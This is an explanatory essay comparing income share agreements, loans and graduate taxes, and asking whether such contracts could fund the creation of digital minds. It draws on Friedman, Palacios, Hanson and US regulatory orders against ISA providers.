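# Income Share Agreements and Equity in People as Models for Funding New Digital Minds

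## What income share agreements and creation debts are

A digital mind is a mind that runs on computers and whose interests matter morally. If making one costs money, and it can earn money once it exists, may its maker take a share of its earnings? People already use a similar contract to pay for education. Under an income share agreement (ISA), a funder pays for a person's training now and receives a fixed percentage of that person's income for a limited time. The funder can be an investor, a school or a state. The economist Milton Friedman proposed the idea in *The Role of Government in Education* (1955), suggesting that investors "buy" a share in a student's earning prospects. United States regulators have since treated ISAs as loans.

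Economists use the term human capital for the skills and knowledge that raise what a person can earn. A funder with an ISA holds equity in human capital, a claim that rises and falls with the person's earnings as a shareholder's claim does with profits. ISAs seem at first sight to suit a new digital mind because, much like most students, it would start with no savings or collateral and could offer only its future earnings.

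### The debt a new mind would owe

A creation debt is an obligation on a new digital mind to repay what it cost to create. Such debts are hypothetical, since no AI system can legally own income today. AI systems are property, as the Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* points out, and the companies that own them keep whatever they earn. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have passed laws denying AI legal personhood, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). A draft Delaware bill would let a company run entirely by an AI own property in its own name, but according to Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), the owner would be the company, not the AI, and a human or another company would hold the equity in it.

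Two published proposals nevertheless come close to a creation debt. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) imagines "uploads", software models of particular human brains that can do jobs and that anyone with the right hardware can copy. In its example, someone offers to pay an uploaded contract lawyer for a copy of her. The copy would start without the original's possessions, spouse or job, and it would need a new artificial brain and body. Hanson argues that the lawyer might agree even if the copy had to borrow the price of both, as long as its wages would cover the repayments and still leave it a life worth living. A footnote adds that the money could come from the original or from anyone else, and that the deal might share risk and so be "more like a joint investment" than a simple loan, which would bring it close to an ISA.

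The other proposal is recent. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, want the law to let AIs make contracts and hold property. One objection is that nobody would pay to build an AI whose wages they could not keep. The Windfall Trust post, a short version of their economic argument, suggests that AI labs could still be rewarded, possibly through "a share of their creations' earnings". The post gives no percentage, time limit or minimum income, so anyone judging the idea has to take those details from human income share agreements.

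Hanson's copy repays the price of its own hardware, while a lab's share would recover the cost of developing the mind, which the lab could spread over every copy it made. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) make a similar distinction when discussing creators' obligations. They count both an AI's original developer and whoever causes a particular instance of it to exist as its creators, and they hold that both must consider its welfare if it has moral status, meaning that its interests matter to some degree for its own sake. So a mind could owe a creation debt to two parties, both of which would also owe it consideration.

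Neither debt includes the running cost, which is the money a digital mind must keep paying for the computing power it runs on. Hanson describes copies that run out of money and face eviction from their own brains, whereas a graduate who goes broke still exists.

### The parts of the contract

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Consent Order* (2021) against Better Future Forward describes how one group of income share agreements worked. Better Future Forward, a nonprofit that funded students in Minnesota, Wisconsin and the Chicago area, advanced students between $1,000 and $35,000 for college costs. In return, each student owed a percentage of their income every month.

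The income floor is the income below which no payment is due. In these contracts, a person whose income reached the floor owed a percentage of all of that month's income. Friedman's formula charges a percentage only of the earnings above the floor, so payments rise gradually. With a 4% share and a $30,000 floor, a graduate whose salary rises from $29,999 to $30,000 goes from owing nothing to owing $1,200 a year under the contracts' rule, but still owes nothing under Friedman's.

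The term is the longest time the payments can run. Better Future Forward's earlier contracts ran for a set period, usually 96 or 144 months, and the funder added up to 60 months to the end to make up for months in which the student earned too little to pay. Its later contracts ended after 20 years, including any months without payment. If a graduate earns next to nothing for five years and then does well, a quarter of the term has already passed under the later rule. Under the earlier rule, all 96 or 144 months of payments still lie ahead, so the graduate bears the cost of the slow start instead of the funder.

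The payment cap is the total at which payments stop, even if the term has not ended. It is usually a multiple of the sum advanced, such as double. In Better Future Forward's later contracts, the cap grew over time. On larger advances it began at 1.1 times the sum and rose at 4.5%, so a student who took $10,000 started with a cap of $11,000. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau observed that this growth worked exactly like interest on an ordinary loan.

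A buy-out lets the person end the contract early for a price. Better Future Forward's earlier contracts set this price at a fixed monthly prepayment amount times the number of months left. If that amount was $200 and 40 months remained, the student could end the contract for $8,000.

These terms give the funder no say over which job the student takes. A control right is a power to direct someone's work, choices or sale, and an ISA on its face gives the funder only a right to money. Whoever owns an AI system today has both control rights and a right to the money it earns.

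### Three graduates

Suppose a funder gives three graduates $10,000 each. Each owes 4% of their income for 10 years, pays nothing in any year they earn less than $30,000, and never pays more than $20,000 in total. Their annual incomes stay at $25,000, $40,000 and $100,000, and payments are due at the end of each year.

The low earner never reaches the floor and pays nothing. The middle earner pays 4% of $40,000, or $1,600, every year for ten years. These payments total $16,000 and give the funder a return of about 9.6% a year. The high earner pays $4,000 a year and reaches the $20,000 cap after five years. The funder's return is about 29% a year because the money comes back sooner.

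The funder pays out $30,000 in total and receives $36,000, collecting $5,600 a year for the first five years and $1,600 a year for the next five. One of the three contracts returns 29% a year, but the low earner brings the return on the pool down to about 4.7%.

Discounting each payment at the pool's 4.7% return, so that later dollars count for less, shows who pays for whom. The middle earner's payments are worth about $12,500 at the start, or $2,500 more than the advance. The high earner's are worth about $17,500, or $7,500 more. Together, these surpluses cover the $10,000 that the low earner never repaid. Without the high earner, the funder would have advanced $20,000 and received $16,000 in undiscounted payments.

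The cap changes this split. Without it, the high earner would pay $40,000 over the ten years and the pool would return about 13% a year. A funder content with 4.7% could then cut everyone's income share from 4% to about 2.7%. The high earner would pay about $27,300, and the middle earner would pay about $10,900 instead of $16,000. A cap that protects the most successful graduate therefore raises the price for the moderately successful one, unless the funder accepts a lower return.

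### The same graduates under other contracts

Three other arrangements could pay for the same training. A fixed loan has a balance and charges interest, and the borrower makes the same payment whatever they earn. An income-contingent loan also has a balance, but the borrower pays a percentage of income toward it, and only above an income threshold. A graduate tax is an extra tax on the earnings of people whose education the state paid for, with no individual balance to clear.

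The table applies all four arrangements to the three graduates. Both loans charge 4.7% interest, to match the pool's return. The fixed loan runs for ten years, and the income-contingent loan takes the same 4% of income, with the same floor, until the borrower repays the balance. The graduate tax takes 1% of income for a 40-year career, again with nothing due under $30,000.

| Contract | Payments stop when | Paid on $25,000 | Paid on $40,000 | Paid on $100,000 |
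|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed loan | the balance reaches zero | $12,800 | $12,800 | $12,800 |
| Income-contingent loan | the balance reaches zero | $0 | $12,100 | $10,900 |
| Income share agreement | the term ends or the cap bites | $0 | $16,000 | $20,000 |
| Graduate tax | the career ends | $0 | $16,000 | $40,000 |

Under the fixed loan everyone owes about $1,276 a year, which is 5% of the low earner's income and little more than 1% of the high earner's. The table also assumes that the low earner pays. If the low earner defaults from the first year, the lender has to charge the other two about 14% to earn the same 4.7%, and it has to do so from the outset because it cannot tell in advance who will default. Friedman thought fixed loans suited training badly because the rate needed to cover the defaults would put off the borrowers who could repay.

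An income-contingent loan protects the low earner, but the other two pay off only their own balances. The high earner finishes in the third year and pays less than the middle earner because less interest has built up. The lender gets back about $23,000 of its $30,000, and someone else, such as taxpayers, has to cover the loss. Under the ISA, the successful participants cover that loss, because they keep paying after they have repaid what they received.

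With no cap and no early finish, a graduate tax goes further, and the high earner pays four times the cost of the training. Friedman's scheme for governments falls between an ISA and a graduate tax, though he did not call it a tax. For each $1,000 received, the graduate would pay the state *x* percent of all earnings above *y* dollars in every future year, along with income tax. Friedman would set *y* near the average earnings of people without the training and choose *x* so that the scheme paid for itself. Unlike a graduate tax, it would apply only to those who chose to take the money, in proportion to how much they took.

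ISAs and income-contingent loans are less distinct than they appear in the table. Better Future Forward's growing cap worked much like a loan balance, and a student who earned enough to reach it would have seen little difference from a loan.

### From graduates to digital minds

Nobody has published the terms of a creation debt in this much detail, so the following is inferred from human income share agreements. An income floor protects a graduate's standard of living, but a digital mind whose floor was set below its running costs might not have enough money left after repayments to keep running. Hanson describes an upload that runs about 260 times as fast as a human brain, and a ten-year term would feel like 2,600 years to it. He also expects uploads that can afford backups to be nearly immortal, which would leave a graduate tax with no natural end.

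A maker could avoid those difficulties by setting a higher income floor, measuring the term in the mind's own time, and capping payments at a low level. Three other difficulties are more fundamental, and the case for treating an ISA as a benign model depends on them.

One question is whether the funding model is financially viable. The funder in the example made a profit only because the high earner signed the same contract as everyone else and kept earning. People who expect to earn a lot may prefer a loan, and people who hand over part of their pay may work less. A maker of digital minds designs its own debtors, so it might avoid both problems or face worse ones.

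Another question is whether the debt can bind the debtor. The three graduates read a contract and agreed to it, but a digital mind could not agree to its creation debt before it existed. Its maker might build it to approve of the debt afterwards, but Bostrom and Shulman warn against relying on that kind of engineered consent.

Finally, a digital mind, unlike a graduate, can be copied, and one that earns well is worth copying. Hanson expects the copies to compete with one another until wages fall close to the least that any of them will accept. It is unclear how much an income share would then be worth and which of the copies would owe it.

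## The case for equity investment in people

Friedman's proposal grew out of a puzzle about professional pay. In the 1930s, professionals in the United States had to earn at most 70% more than other workers to recover the extra cost of their training, including interest. *Income from Independent Professional Practice* (Friedman and Kuznets, 1945) estimated that they actually earned two to three times as much as other workers. Friedman and his fellow economist Simon Kuznets concluded that differences in natural ability could explain only part of the gap. If training paid this well, more people should have trained, until the extra pay fell to match the cost. Something seemed to be keeping them out. Friedman and Kuznets briefly mentioned that people might sell "shares" in their future income to pay for training. *Milton Friedman and the finance of higher education* (Barr, 2016) credits Friedman's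 1955 essay with the first worked-out version of the idea.

### Why training is hard to borrow for

Friedman points out that a lender who finances a building can take a mortgage on it and sell it if the borrower stops paying. A lender who finances a doctor's training has no such security, because "in a non-slave state" nobody can buy or sell the doctor. Friedman adds that a person would make poor collateral even if the law allowed it, because a person's output depends on their willingness to work, while a building keeps its value whoever owns it.

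Training is also a risky investment. Its average return is high, but individual returns vary widely. Death and disability cause some of this variation, though Friedman thought that ability, energy and luck mattered more. Lenders need to charge enough interest to cover defaults, which deters good borrowers and, Friedman adds, might break usury laws. Borrowers who owned other property would be especially wary, since they might have to sell it to keep up the payments.

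Companies with uncertain prospects face the same difficulty and raise money by selling shares. Limited liability means that shareholders cannot lose more than they put in. Friedman wanted an equivalent for students, in which the funder's loss stops at the amount advanced. Payments from successful students then make up for losses on unsuccessful ones, as the high earner's did in the three-graduate example.

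Friedman noted in a footnote to the essay that he had heard fixed loans were a common way to pay for university in Sweden, at moderate interest rates. He guessed that Swedish graduates' incomes varied less than American graduates', so fewer borrowers would fail to repay, but he doubted that this was the whole explanation and called for further study. If his guess was right, the case for equity depends on how unequal and unpredictable earnings are, and an ordinary loan may do just as well where earnings are predictable.

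Friedman also defended equity investment on grounds of fairness. When only families with money can pay for expensive training, their children enter the professions sheltered from competition with equally able people who could not raise the funds. Wider access to capital would weaken that privilege without redistributing anyone's income.

### Why investors had stayed away

If these contracts were so profitable, investors should already have been offering them. Friedman's main explanation for why they weren't was administrative cost. A funder would have to follow people for decades as they moved around the country and get accurate statements of their income each year. A small funder with clients scattered over a wide area would pay the most per contract.

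Friedman suspected that attitudes mattered too, because the idea was new and people disliked treating an investment in a human being like an investment in a machine. He conceded that such a contract was economically equivalent to "partial slavery", but he saw no legal obstacle and expected any public condemnation to be irrational. Life insurance companies, which he thought best suited to the business, also faced legal and customary limits on what they could invest in. Even so, he believed that the first companies to enter could earn enough to justify extremely high administrative costs.

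In another footnote, Friedman finds it amusing to speculate about how they might do it. The first funders could set very high standards and pick the best candidates. They could then advertise their choices, so that "Training financed by XYZ Insurance Company" would reassure patients as a Good Housekeeping seal reassured shoppers. The company could also provide common services to "its" physicians, lawyers and dentists. Each step would raise the earnings in which the company held a share.

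The footnote is in tension with Friedman's argument about fairness. A funder that accepts only the most promising candidates would help able people who lacked money but do little for anyone whose prospects were hard to judge at eighteen. Friedman wanted terms to vary with expected earnings, as life insurance premiums vary with life expectancy. That was one reason he preferred private funders to a government scheme, which he feared would become a political football.

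### From a proposal to a market

Miguel Palacios, a finance scholar, worked out how such a market might operate. He calls an ISA a human capital contract. *Human Capital Contracts* (Palacios 2002), a paper for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gives the example of John, who needs $10,000 for his last year of college. A fund considers his school, field of study and grades, and offers him the money for 4% of his income over the ten years after he finishes. The contract has no payment cap, and because it has no income floor, John would pay back the full $10,000 even if he averaged only $25,000 a year.

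Palacios argues that the investor is better placed than John to bear this risk, because a fund can hold shares in thousands of careers and its total receipts will vary much less than any one person's pay. He expects such contracts to "virtually eliminate" default caused by financial distress, since a payment that falls with income is usually affordable. Funds could later sell parts of their portfolios to other investors, which would bring in more money and lower the price to students.

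Charitable funders could benefit too. In Palacios's example, a donor with $10,000 can give ten students scholarships of $1,000 each. If the students instead signed contracts and each repaid $500 in present value, the same donation would eventually fund twenty students, while still giving each one more than they repaid.

Palacios also thinks the price of a contract would be useful information. John's price is 0.4% of his income for each $1,000 he receives. If students at two law schools could get the same price, that would mean investors expected them to earn about the same. The student at the more expensive school would then give up a larger share of income for no financial gain. Students choosing a school or a subject rarely have such a forecast from someone with money at stake.

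The same pricing would produce unequal terms. If investors expected one group of students to earn 20% less than another, they would ask that group for 5% of income and the other for 4%. Palacios acknowledges that women and racial minorities might receive worse offers, but argues that the contracts would reflect the gap in earnings without causing it. That answer is incomplete, because people who earned less because of discrimination would also give up a larger share of their income. Funders can choose to offer equal terms, as MyRichUncle did by charging men and women the same. Palacios believed it was the only company offering such contracts in 2002.

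Palacios rejects the comparison with slavery. He argues that a lack of free will is what makes someone a slave, and a graduate who owes 4% of their income can still take any job or none. He is more critical of contracts in which a company pays for someone's education in exchange for a commitment to work there, because those do restrict the person's choices. A digital mind that had to work for its maker would be restricted in the same way, whatever share of its wages it kept.

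Palacios's book *Investing in Human Capital* (2004) applies the idea to larger sums. In its introduction, a student receives $100,000 in exchange for 10% of his income over twenty years. The investor would earn a 6% return if the student's starting salary were about $63,000 and rose by 4% a year.

Less careful versions of the case make the contracts look cheaper than they are. *Human Capital Contracts*, a post on the forum LessWrong that shares its title with Palacios's paper, compares two ways to repay $100,000 over twenty years on a starting salary of $50,000. A loan at 6% would take 17% of the first year's pay, and according to the post, just over 5% of income would give an investor the same return. But a share that small would return 6% only if pay grew by about 13% a year, to more than $500,000. If pay grew by 4% a year, the investor would need nearly 13% of income. The graduate would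 then pay about $6,300 in the first year, compared with $8,700 on the loan, and about $13,300 in the last year.

The remaining advantage of the income share is that it insures the graduate against low earnings. Over a career that goes as planned, the two contracts are worth the same. But if the graduate's starting salary is half what everyone expected, the loan still costs $8,700 a year, or 35% of income, while the share costs about $3,150.

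### A stake in someone else's pay

Friedman's XYZ Insurance Company would help its doctors because it shared in their earnings. The economist Robin Hanson, who wrote about uploads in 1994, has built several proposals around this incentive on his blog, Overcoming Bias.

Hanson began by discussing a novel in his Overcoming Bias post *Unincorporated Man*. In the novel, everyone is born owing 20% of their future income to their parents and 5% to the government. They sell another 12% to 15% to their university, and more for other training. Anyone left with less than half of their own shares must let the majority shareholders decide where they live and work. Hanson calls this "a reasonable system", but would improve it with non-voting stock, which would pay investors without letting them give orders.

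People can sell too much of themselves even if the shares carry no votes. *Overselling* (2010), a post on the blog The Big Questions that responds to Hanson, reports that by the age of 27 the singer Dean Martin had sold 10% of his earnings to a record company, 55% to two managers and 25% to the mobster Frank Costello, leaving him 10%. The LessWrong post suggests a legal limit on how much of themselves people can sell. But it also predicts that for-profit investors would avoid buying anyone outright, since a person who keeps nothing has no reason to work.

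Hanson's main proposal, in Overcoming Bias' *Sell Tax Rights To Make Agents*, is for the government to auction the right to receive a given person's future taxes, "ideally at birth". Governments already take part of everyone's income in tax but do little to help any particular taxpayer earn more. The auction winner would profit whenever the person earned more, and so would have a reason to advise them, recommend them to employers and look after their health, but could influence them only by persuasion. The person would owe the same tax as before, and the tax authority would still collect it.

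Overcoming Bias' *Replace Govt As Career Agent* compares the arrangement with existing jobs. Agents for actors and musicians take 10% to 20% of their clients' pay, sports agents take 4% to 10%, and headhunters take 18% to 25% of a first year's salary. Hanson concedes that an agent would prefer work to fun more often than the client would, but says the same is true of teachers, parents and lawyers, whose advice people still find useful.

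Many readers disliked the idea, and 53% of Hanson's Twitter followers rejected it in a poll. He came to think the main problem was that the taxpayer had not chosen the agent. In Overcoming Bias' *Divorcing Tax Career Agents*, he suggests creating the agent only when the taxpayer asks for one, letting the taxpayer set a time limit, and taxing the agent's holding in a way that encourages unpopular agents to sell. Overcoming Bias' *Are You Your Best Career Agent?* adds that people could buy the rights to their own taxes. They would then keep more of each extra dollar and have a stronger reason to earn it.

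These posts rest on analogy, and Hanson recommends starting with small experiments. Ordinary ISAs also give the funder a small share of income, and so little reason to help the graduate earn more. If a graduate gets a lasting raise of $1,000 a year, a funder with 4% of their income for ten years gains at most $400, which would not pay for much individual advice. A larger share would give the funder more reason to help, but the graduate less reason to earn. Friedman's common services avoid some of this conflict, because a company can spread their cost over everyone it funds.

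### What operating schemes report

The market is much smaller than Friedman's talk of great potential gains would suggest. Funders of income share agreements and similar contracts have backed more than 52,000 students with over $717 million, or about $13,800 per student, according to the Global ISA Alliance's *Global Coalition Launches First Standards for Excellence in Outcomes-Based Education Finance* (2026). The Alliance is a membership body for these funders, and its steering committee includes Better Future Forward, the nonprofit behind the contracts in the 2021 consent order. Its members operate in 24 countries and must now publish yearly figures on whom they fund, whether students finish and find work, and whether the funder is financially sound.

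The results in the Alliance's press release are self-reported. Lumni, which funds students in Latin America, reports that 84% of them graduate, compared with national averages of about 50%. Chancen International, a funder based in Rwanda, reports writing off 0.35% of its funding. Studierenden Gesellschaft in Germany has run for nearly thirty years and reports that it has covered its own costs since 2020. The Alliance says it still hopes to build an independent research program.

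Lumni's graduation rate is hard to interpret because the release doesn't compare the students Lumni funded with similar students it didn't fund. A funder that selects applicants for their prospects, as Palacios and Friedman both recommend, would expect them to graduate more often than average even if the contract made no difference.

Chancen's write-off rate is even weaker evidence of whether the finance works. A lender writes off money that a borrower owes and will not pay, but a graduate below the income floor owes nothing. In the three-graduate example, the low earner cost the funder $10,000 and left no debt to write off. Without the high earner, the funder would have lost money overall and still had a write-off rate of zero. The release does not define the rate, so it may include some of these losses. A low rate mainly suggests that people who owe money pay it, which matters to a funder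 worried about evasion. The return on the whole pool, including graduates who earn too little to pay, would show whether investors can make money.

One of Chancen's donors, the Mulago Foundation, says that this is still unproven. Its *Chancen International*, updated in September 2025, gives a repayment rate of 95% so far and says that Chancen now has to show "that returns are sufficient to attract investors". Mulago has given Chancen $2.1 million in grants, so it has an interest in Chancen's success. Some money is coming from investors, including through a fund for Chancen's African students described in ImpactAlpha's *Chancen International's Future of Work Fund lands $29 million*. In Europe, public institutions carry part of the risk. The European Investment Fund covers up to 80% of the default risk in a Croatian scheme for software engineering students, according to Bug's *Sveučilište Algebra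 Bernays uvodi odgođeno plaćanje školarine*.

Chancen has gone further than the Alliance in looking for outside evidence. Chancen International's *Our Impact* claims that every $1 invested in a student generates $60 in lifetime income. The figure comes from a study in Rwanda, carried out with the University of Groningen, of 2022 and 2023 applicants who missed out because places were limited. Rejected applicants are a better comparison than the national average, but they may still differ from the people Chancen chose, and nobody has yet observed recent graduates' lifetime earnings. A randomized trial, also with Groningen, would deal with the selection problem, and Chancen expects results in 2027.

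*Equity and Incentives in Household Finance*, a separate registered field experiment with Chancen graduates, ran from November 2023 to December 2025. It offered randomly chosen graduates a lower income share in exchange for an extra upfront payment and tracked their repayments, income and employment. The trial due in 2027 should show whether funding helps students, while this experiment provides evidence on whether the income share itself changes their behavior.

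### What the view implies for a created mind

Applying these arguments to a creation debt is an inference. Friedman's argument applies only if the mind is free. A maker that owned the mind would have the collateral that a student's lender lacks, and could take all the mind's earnings without a contract. If the law recognized the mind as a person who could not be sold, the maker would have the same reasons as Friedman's lender to prefer a share of earnings to a loan.

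Suppose a mind costs $30,000 a year to run and its maker expects it to earn $50,000. The maker wants $8,000 a year and could ask for a fixed payment, for 16% of everything the mind earns, or for 40% of what it earns above its running costs. All three bring in $8,000 if the mind earns $50,000. The table shows what the mind has left after paying its maker and its running costs.

| The mind earns | Fixed debt of $8,000 | 16% of all earnings | 40% of earnings above running costs |
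|---|---|---|---|
| $35,000 | –$3,000 | –$600 | $3,000 |
| $50,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| $100,000 | $62,000 | $54,000 | $42,000 |

In a bad year, the fixed debt leaves the mind unable to cover its running costs. A share of all earnings shrinks the shortfall without removing it. If the mind earns enough to cover its running costs, only a share of what remains after them is sure to leave it able to continue. The equity view therefore supports a kinder contract than a loan, but how much kinder depends on whether the share applies to all earnings or only to those above running costs. The drawback is that the mind gives up 40 cents of every extra dollar.

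Equity is most valuable to a mind whose earnings nobody can predict, but a maker might be able to predict its minds' earnings far better than a college can predict its students'. Friedman's guess about Sweden suggests that a modest fixed loan could then work well, and the mind would keep everything it earned beyond the payments.

The more ambitious claim is that income shares could pay for good lives that would otherwise never begin. In *Robust Efficient Fertility*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that nearly everyone in a rich society would pay more to exist than it cost to create them. Parents and children could therefore both gain from a deal in which the child later repays the parents, through either a debt or a share of income. The parents could sell that claim to investors to cover the cost of raising the child. Hanson says people have too few children because the law forbids such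 deals. He prefers equity to debt because it rewards parents more when their children earn more.

A child cannot agree to anything before it exists, so Hanson proposes a betting market as a substitute. People would bet on whether the child, once grown, would say they would rather not have existed, and the deal would go ahead if the market put the chance below 10%. He chose that threshold because he doubts that the harm of a regretted life is usually more than nine times the gain from a welcome one. However, in his chapter *How human capital contracts work*, Palacios limits human capital contracts to people of legal maturity, which excludes schoolchildren and would exclude any mind that did not yet exist.

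A deal passes Hanson's test if the child would not regret existing, even if the terms are unfair. A maker could take nearly everything a mind earned above its running costs and still pass, as long as the mind preferred existing to never having existed. An income share creates an extra life only if the maker would not have created the mind without it. If the maker would have created the mind anyway, perhaps to sell its services, the share only moves money from the mind to the maker. The argument from good lives therefore justifies only the smallest share that would persuade the maker to create the mind.

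## The case that an income share agreement is a loan

Friedman saw no legal obstacle to investors buying a share of a student's future earnings, and funders in the United States still offer such contracts. The dispute has been over which rules apply to these contracts. Starting in 2021, state and federal agencies said that a funder who pays for training now and collects from the student later has made a loan. If the agencies are right, the funder has to disclose the cost as a lender does, let the student pay early without a penalty, and hold a license in states that require one.

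### California's order against Meratas

Meratas, a New York company that ran ISA programs for schools, applied in April 2021 for a license under California's Student Loan Servicing Act, which covers companies that collect student loan payments. That August, California's Department of Financial Protection and Innovation (DFPI) agreed to license it for a year, with conditions. The agreement included a finding that ISAs made solely to finance postsecondary education are "student loans" under the Act, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *California DFPI announces agreement with program manager of income share agreements* (2021).

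The DFPI relied on the wording of the statute. According to the National Law Review, the Act's definition of a student loan covers every kind of loan or credit, and the DFPI found nothing in it that excludes contingent debt, which someone has to pay only if a particular event happens, such as a graduate's income reaching the floor. The DFPI therefore did not have to show that every student would pay. The statute's silence on contingent debt is weak evidence that legislators meant to cover ISAs, since few of them are likely to have had ISAs in mind. But broad phrases like "extension of credit" help stop lenders from escaping the law by redesigning the loan.

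Bulger and Lewis (2021), in *Income Share Agreements and the DFPI*, reported that most ISA providers and servicers still denied that their products were loans or consumer credit. They worked at a consumer law center at the University of California, Berkeley, and wanted regulators to treat ISAs as loans. They also credited the Meratas order with laying the groundwork for federal action a month later.

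A license brings routine supervision, so a regulator can act without waiting for a student to complain about a contract. Meratas had to file a report with the DFPI by March 15 each year, and in 2024 it filed 25 days late, after five email reminders. In its second consent order with California, in May 2024, Meratas agreed to give up its license.

### Better Future Forward and the meaning of credit

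On September 7, 2021, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued an order after examining the contracts of the nonprofit Better Future Forward. The nonprofit had printed "THIS IS NOT A LOAN" across the top of its application forms and told students that an income share agreement "does not create debt".

The Bureau relied on the Consumer Financial Protection Act, which defines credit as the right "to defer payment of a debt, incur debt and defer its payment", or to buy something and pay for it later. It concluded that Better Future Forward was giving credit, because the organization advanced money for tuition and let students pay it back out of later income. The Bureau therefore found the organization's statements to the contrary deceptive.

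A graduate who never earned enough would never pay. The Bureau noted that a month's payment could be zero and gave no separate argument for calling the arrangement a debt. Its conclusion depends on the definition, which is based on whether payment comes later and does not mention whether payment is certain. Income-driven repayment plans could already set a low earner's monthly payment on a federal student loan at zero, and people still considered it a loan.

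That comparison has a limit, because a federal borrower always has a balance. Students on Better Future Forward's later contracts had something close to one, because their payment cap grew at 4.5% or 7%, much as a loan balance grows with interest. In the CFPB's press release, acting director Dave Uejio said that "regardless of the name on the label, these products are credit". That conclusion is easier to defend for Better Future Forward's later contracts than for ones without a growing cap.

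Better Future Forward settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested the Bureau's reasoning. The Bureau imposed no fine because the nonprofit had cooperated.

### What lenders must disclose

Because the contracts counted as credit, Better Future Forward had to make the disclosures required by Regulation Z, which implements the Truth in Lending Act. It left out the amount financed (the money the student receives), the finance charge (the cost of the credit in dollars), and the annual percentage rate (that cost as a yearly rate, which lets students compare offers).

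Private student lenders must also warn applicants that they may still have to repay after filing for bankruptcy. The nonprofit had not given this warning, although it did not object when students asked a bankruptcy court to cancel their ISAs. The Bureau required it to continue not objecting, to write to everyone with an outstanding contract, and to give them the missing disclosures.

### Why the payment cap was a penalty

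Private student lenders may not charge borrowers for repaying early. The Bureau found that Better Future Forward had done so in its larger contracts, because the cap started at 1.1 times the advance. A student who paid early could owe more than the advance plus growth.

Suppose the highest earner in the three-graduate example receives $10,000 under Better Future Forward's terms and pays 4% of a $100,000 income, or $4,000 a year. The cap starts at $11,000 and grows by 4.5% a year. The table compares paying on schedule with paying everything after one year, and also includes the middle earner, who pays $1,600 a year.

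| Graduate | Contract ends in | Total paid | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle earner, on schedule | year 9 | $13,500 | 6.8% |
| High earner, on schedule | year 3 | $12,000 | 9.7% |
| High earner, paying early | year 1 | $11,500 | 15% |

All three would pay 4.5% a year without the added 10%. The 10% raises the yearly cost more for graduates who pay sooner, because the same $1,000 is spread over less time. The Bureau ordered the nonprofit to recalculate every larger contract as if it had never added the 10%.

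The cap in the original example was a flat $20,000. If the high earner ended the agreement after a single payment of $4,000, they would owe another $16,000 at once. They would then have paid $20,000 for one year's use of $10,000, a cost of 100%. The Bureau's reasoning seems to count more strongly against that cap than against Better Future Forward's. But the Bureau did not rule on flat caps in 2021, and it made no finding about prepayment in its 2024 order against BloomTech, a coding school whose flat cap was often $10,000 above its tuition price.

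The prepayment rule for private student loans weakens the case that an ISA is equity, because the funder needs successful graduates to overpay and the rule lets them leave before they do. Suppose the high earner could leave after one year by paying the advance plus 4.7%, the return that the whole pool earned in the original example. The funder would receive $10,470 from the high earner and $16,000 from the middle earner, or $26,470 on the $30,000 it had advanced. It could make up the loss by raising the growth rate on everyone's cap, but ordinary lenders cover defaults in the same way.

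### The Education Department extends the rule to colleges

Six months after the order, the Department of Education applied the same reasoning to colleges. The Office of Postsecondary Education's *Income Share Agreements and Private Education Loan Requirements* (2022), a notice dated March 2, argued that the Higher Education Act takes its definition of a private education loan from the Truth in Lending Act, so an ISA that meets the definition in one law meets it in the other.

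This gave duties to any college that takes part in federal student aid. If the college recommends or promotes an ISA, it must choose the funder in the students' interest, keep a code of conduct for its staff and make extra disclosures. It also must not take a share of the lender's revenue. A college that sent students to an outside funder in return for part of the proceeds would risk breaking the ban on revenue sharing, even if it saw the payment as its own stake in their success.

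The Department wrote that private loans typically have a fixed or variable interest rate and regular installments, and that ISAs "have these features too". Better Future Forward's growing cap fits that description, but the claim is overstated for ISAs in general, because an ISA with a flat cap or no cap has no interest rate in its terms.

The notice also did not cover a large part of the market. RAND, a research organization, found two distinct sectors, colleges that take federal student aid and institutions outside that system, which are mostly workforce trainers. The most serious case so far involved a school in the second sector.

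### BloomTech

BloomTech, formerly Lambda School, taught web development, data science and similar subjects online in courses of six to nine months. Between 2017 and 2023 it signed more than 11,000 ISAs. In a 2024 order against BloomTech and its chief executive, Austen Allred, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau found that the school had sought out students with few other ways to pay. Nearly half of its students had no college degree or professional accreditation when they enrolled.

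BloomTech told these students that its ISA was not a loan, carried no finance charge and was free of risk. It also claimed to have found jobs for 86% of its students within six months, and later for at least 71%. It told investors the figure was closer to 50%, and for 2020 graduates it was around 30% in the first half of 2021. Allred once announced a 100% placement rate for a group that he privately admitted consisted of one student.

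The contract took 17% of a graduate's pre-tax income once they earned $50,000 in a related job. Payments stopped after 24 installments or $30,000, and any remaining obligation ended after five years. Tuition was $20,000 for most of this period. A graduate earning $50,000 paid about $708 a month and $17,000 in total, which was less than tuition. A graduate earning about $88,000 or more paid the full $30,000. Those who completed their payments paid $24,000 on average, and the Bureau counted the $4,000 above tuition as the finance charge.

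A graduate who missed one payment, or failed to report a change in income, was in default. The full $30,000 immediately became due, and BloomTech could send the account to a debt collector and damage the graduate's credit record. Default therefore replaced the obligation to pay a share of income with an obligation to pay a fixed sum, regardless of income. This term is hard to reconcile with the claim that the contract created no debt.

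The school's strongest selling point, advertised as "We don't get paid until you do," was the one that Friedman and Hanson make for equity in people. But it sold many of the contracts to investors soon after students signed them, typically for $7,000 to $10,000 each, and earned far more from these sales than from graduates' payments on the contracts it kept. Internally, it recognized that it could profit by enrolling more students and placing fewer than half of them in qualifying jobs. The Bureau called this abusive because BloomTech had taken unreasonable advantage of students who trusted it to act in their interests.

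The investors' price also seems a more realistic forecast than the advertisements. If half the students paid the $24,000 average and the rest paid nothing, an investor would collect $12,000 per contract over several years, so $7,000 to $10,000 would be a plausible price. If 86% paid, the investor would collect more than $20,000. Palacios had hoped the price of such contracts would give students this kind of information.

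Selling the contracts created another problem. A student who was taught poorly might have a legal claim against the school, but now owed the money to an investor. The federal Holder Rule addresses this by requiring the contract to include a notice that lets the student raise the same claims against whoever holds it, but BloomTech had left the notice out.

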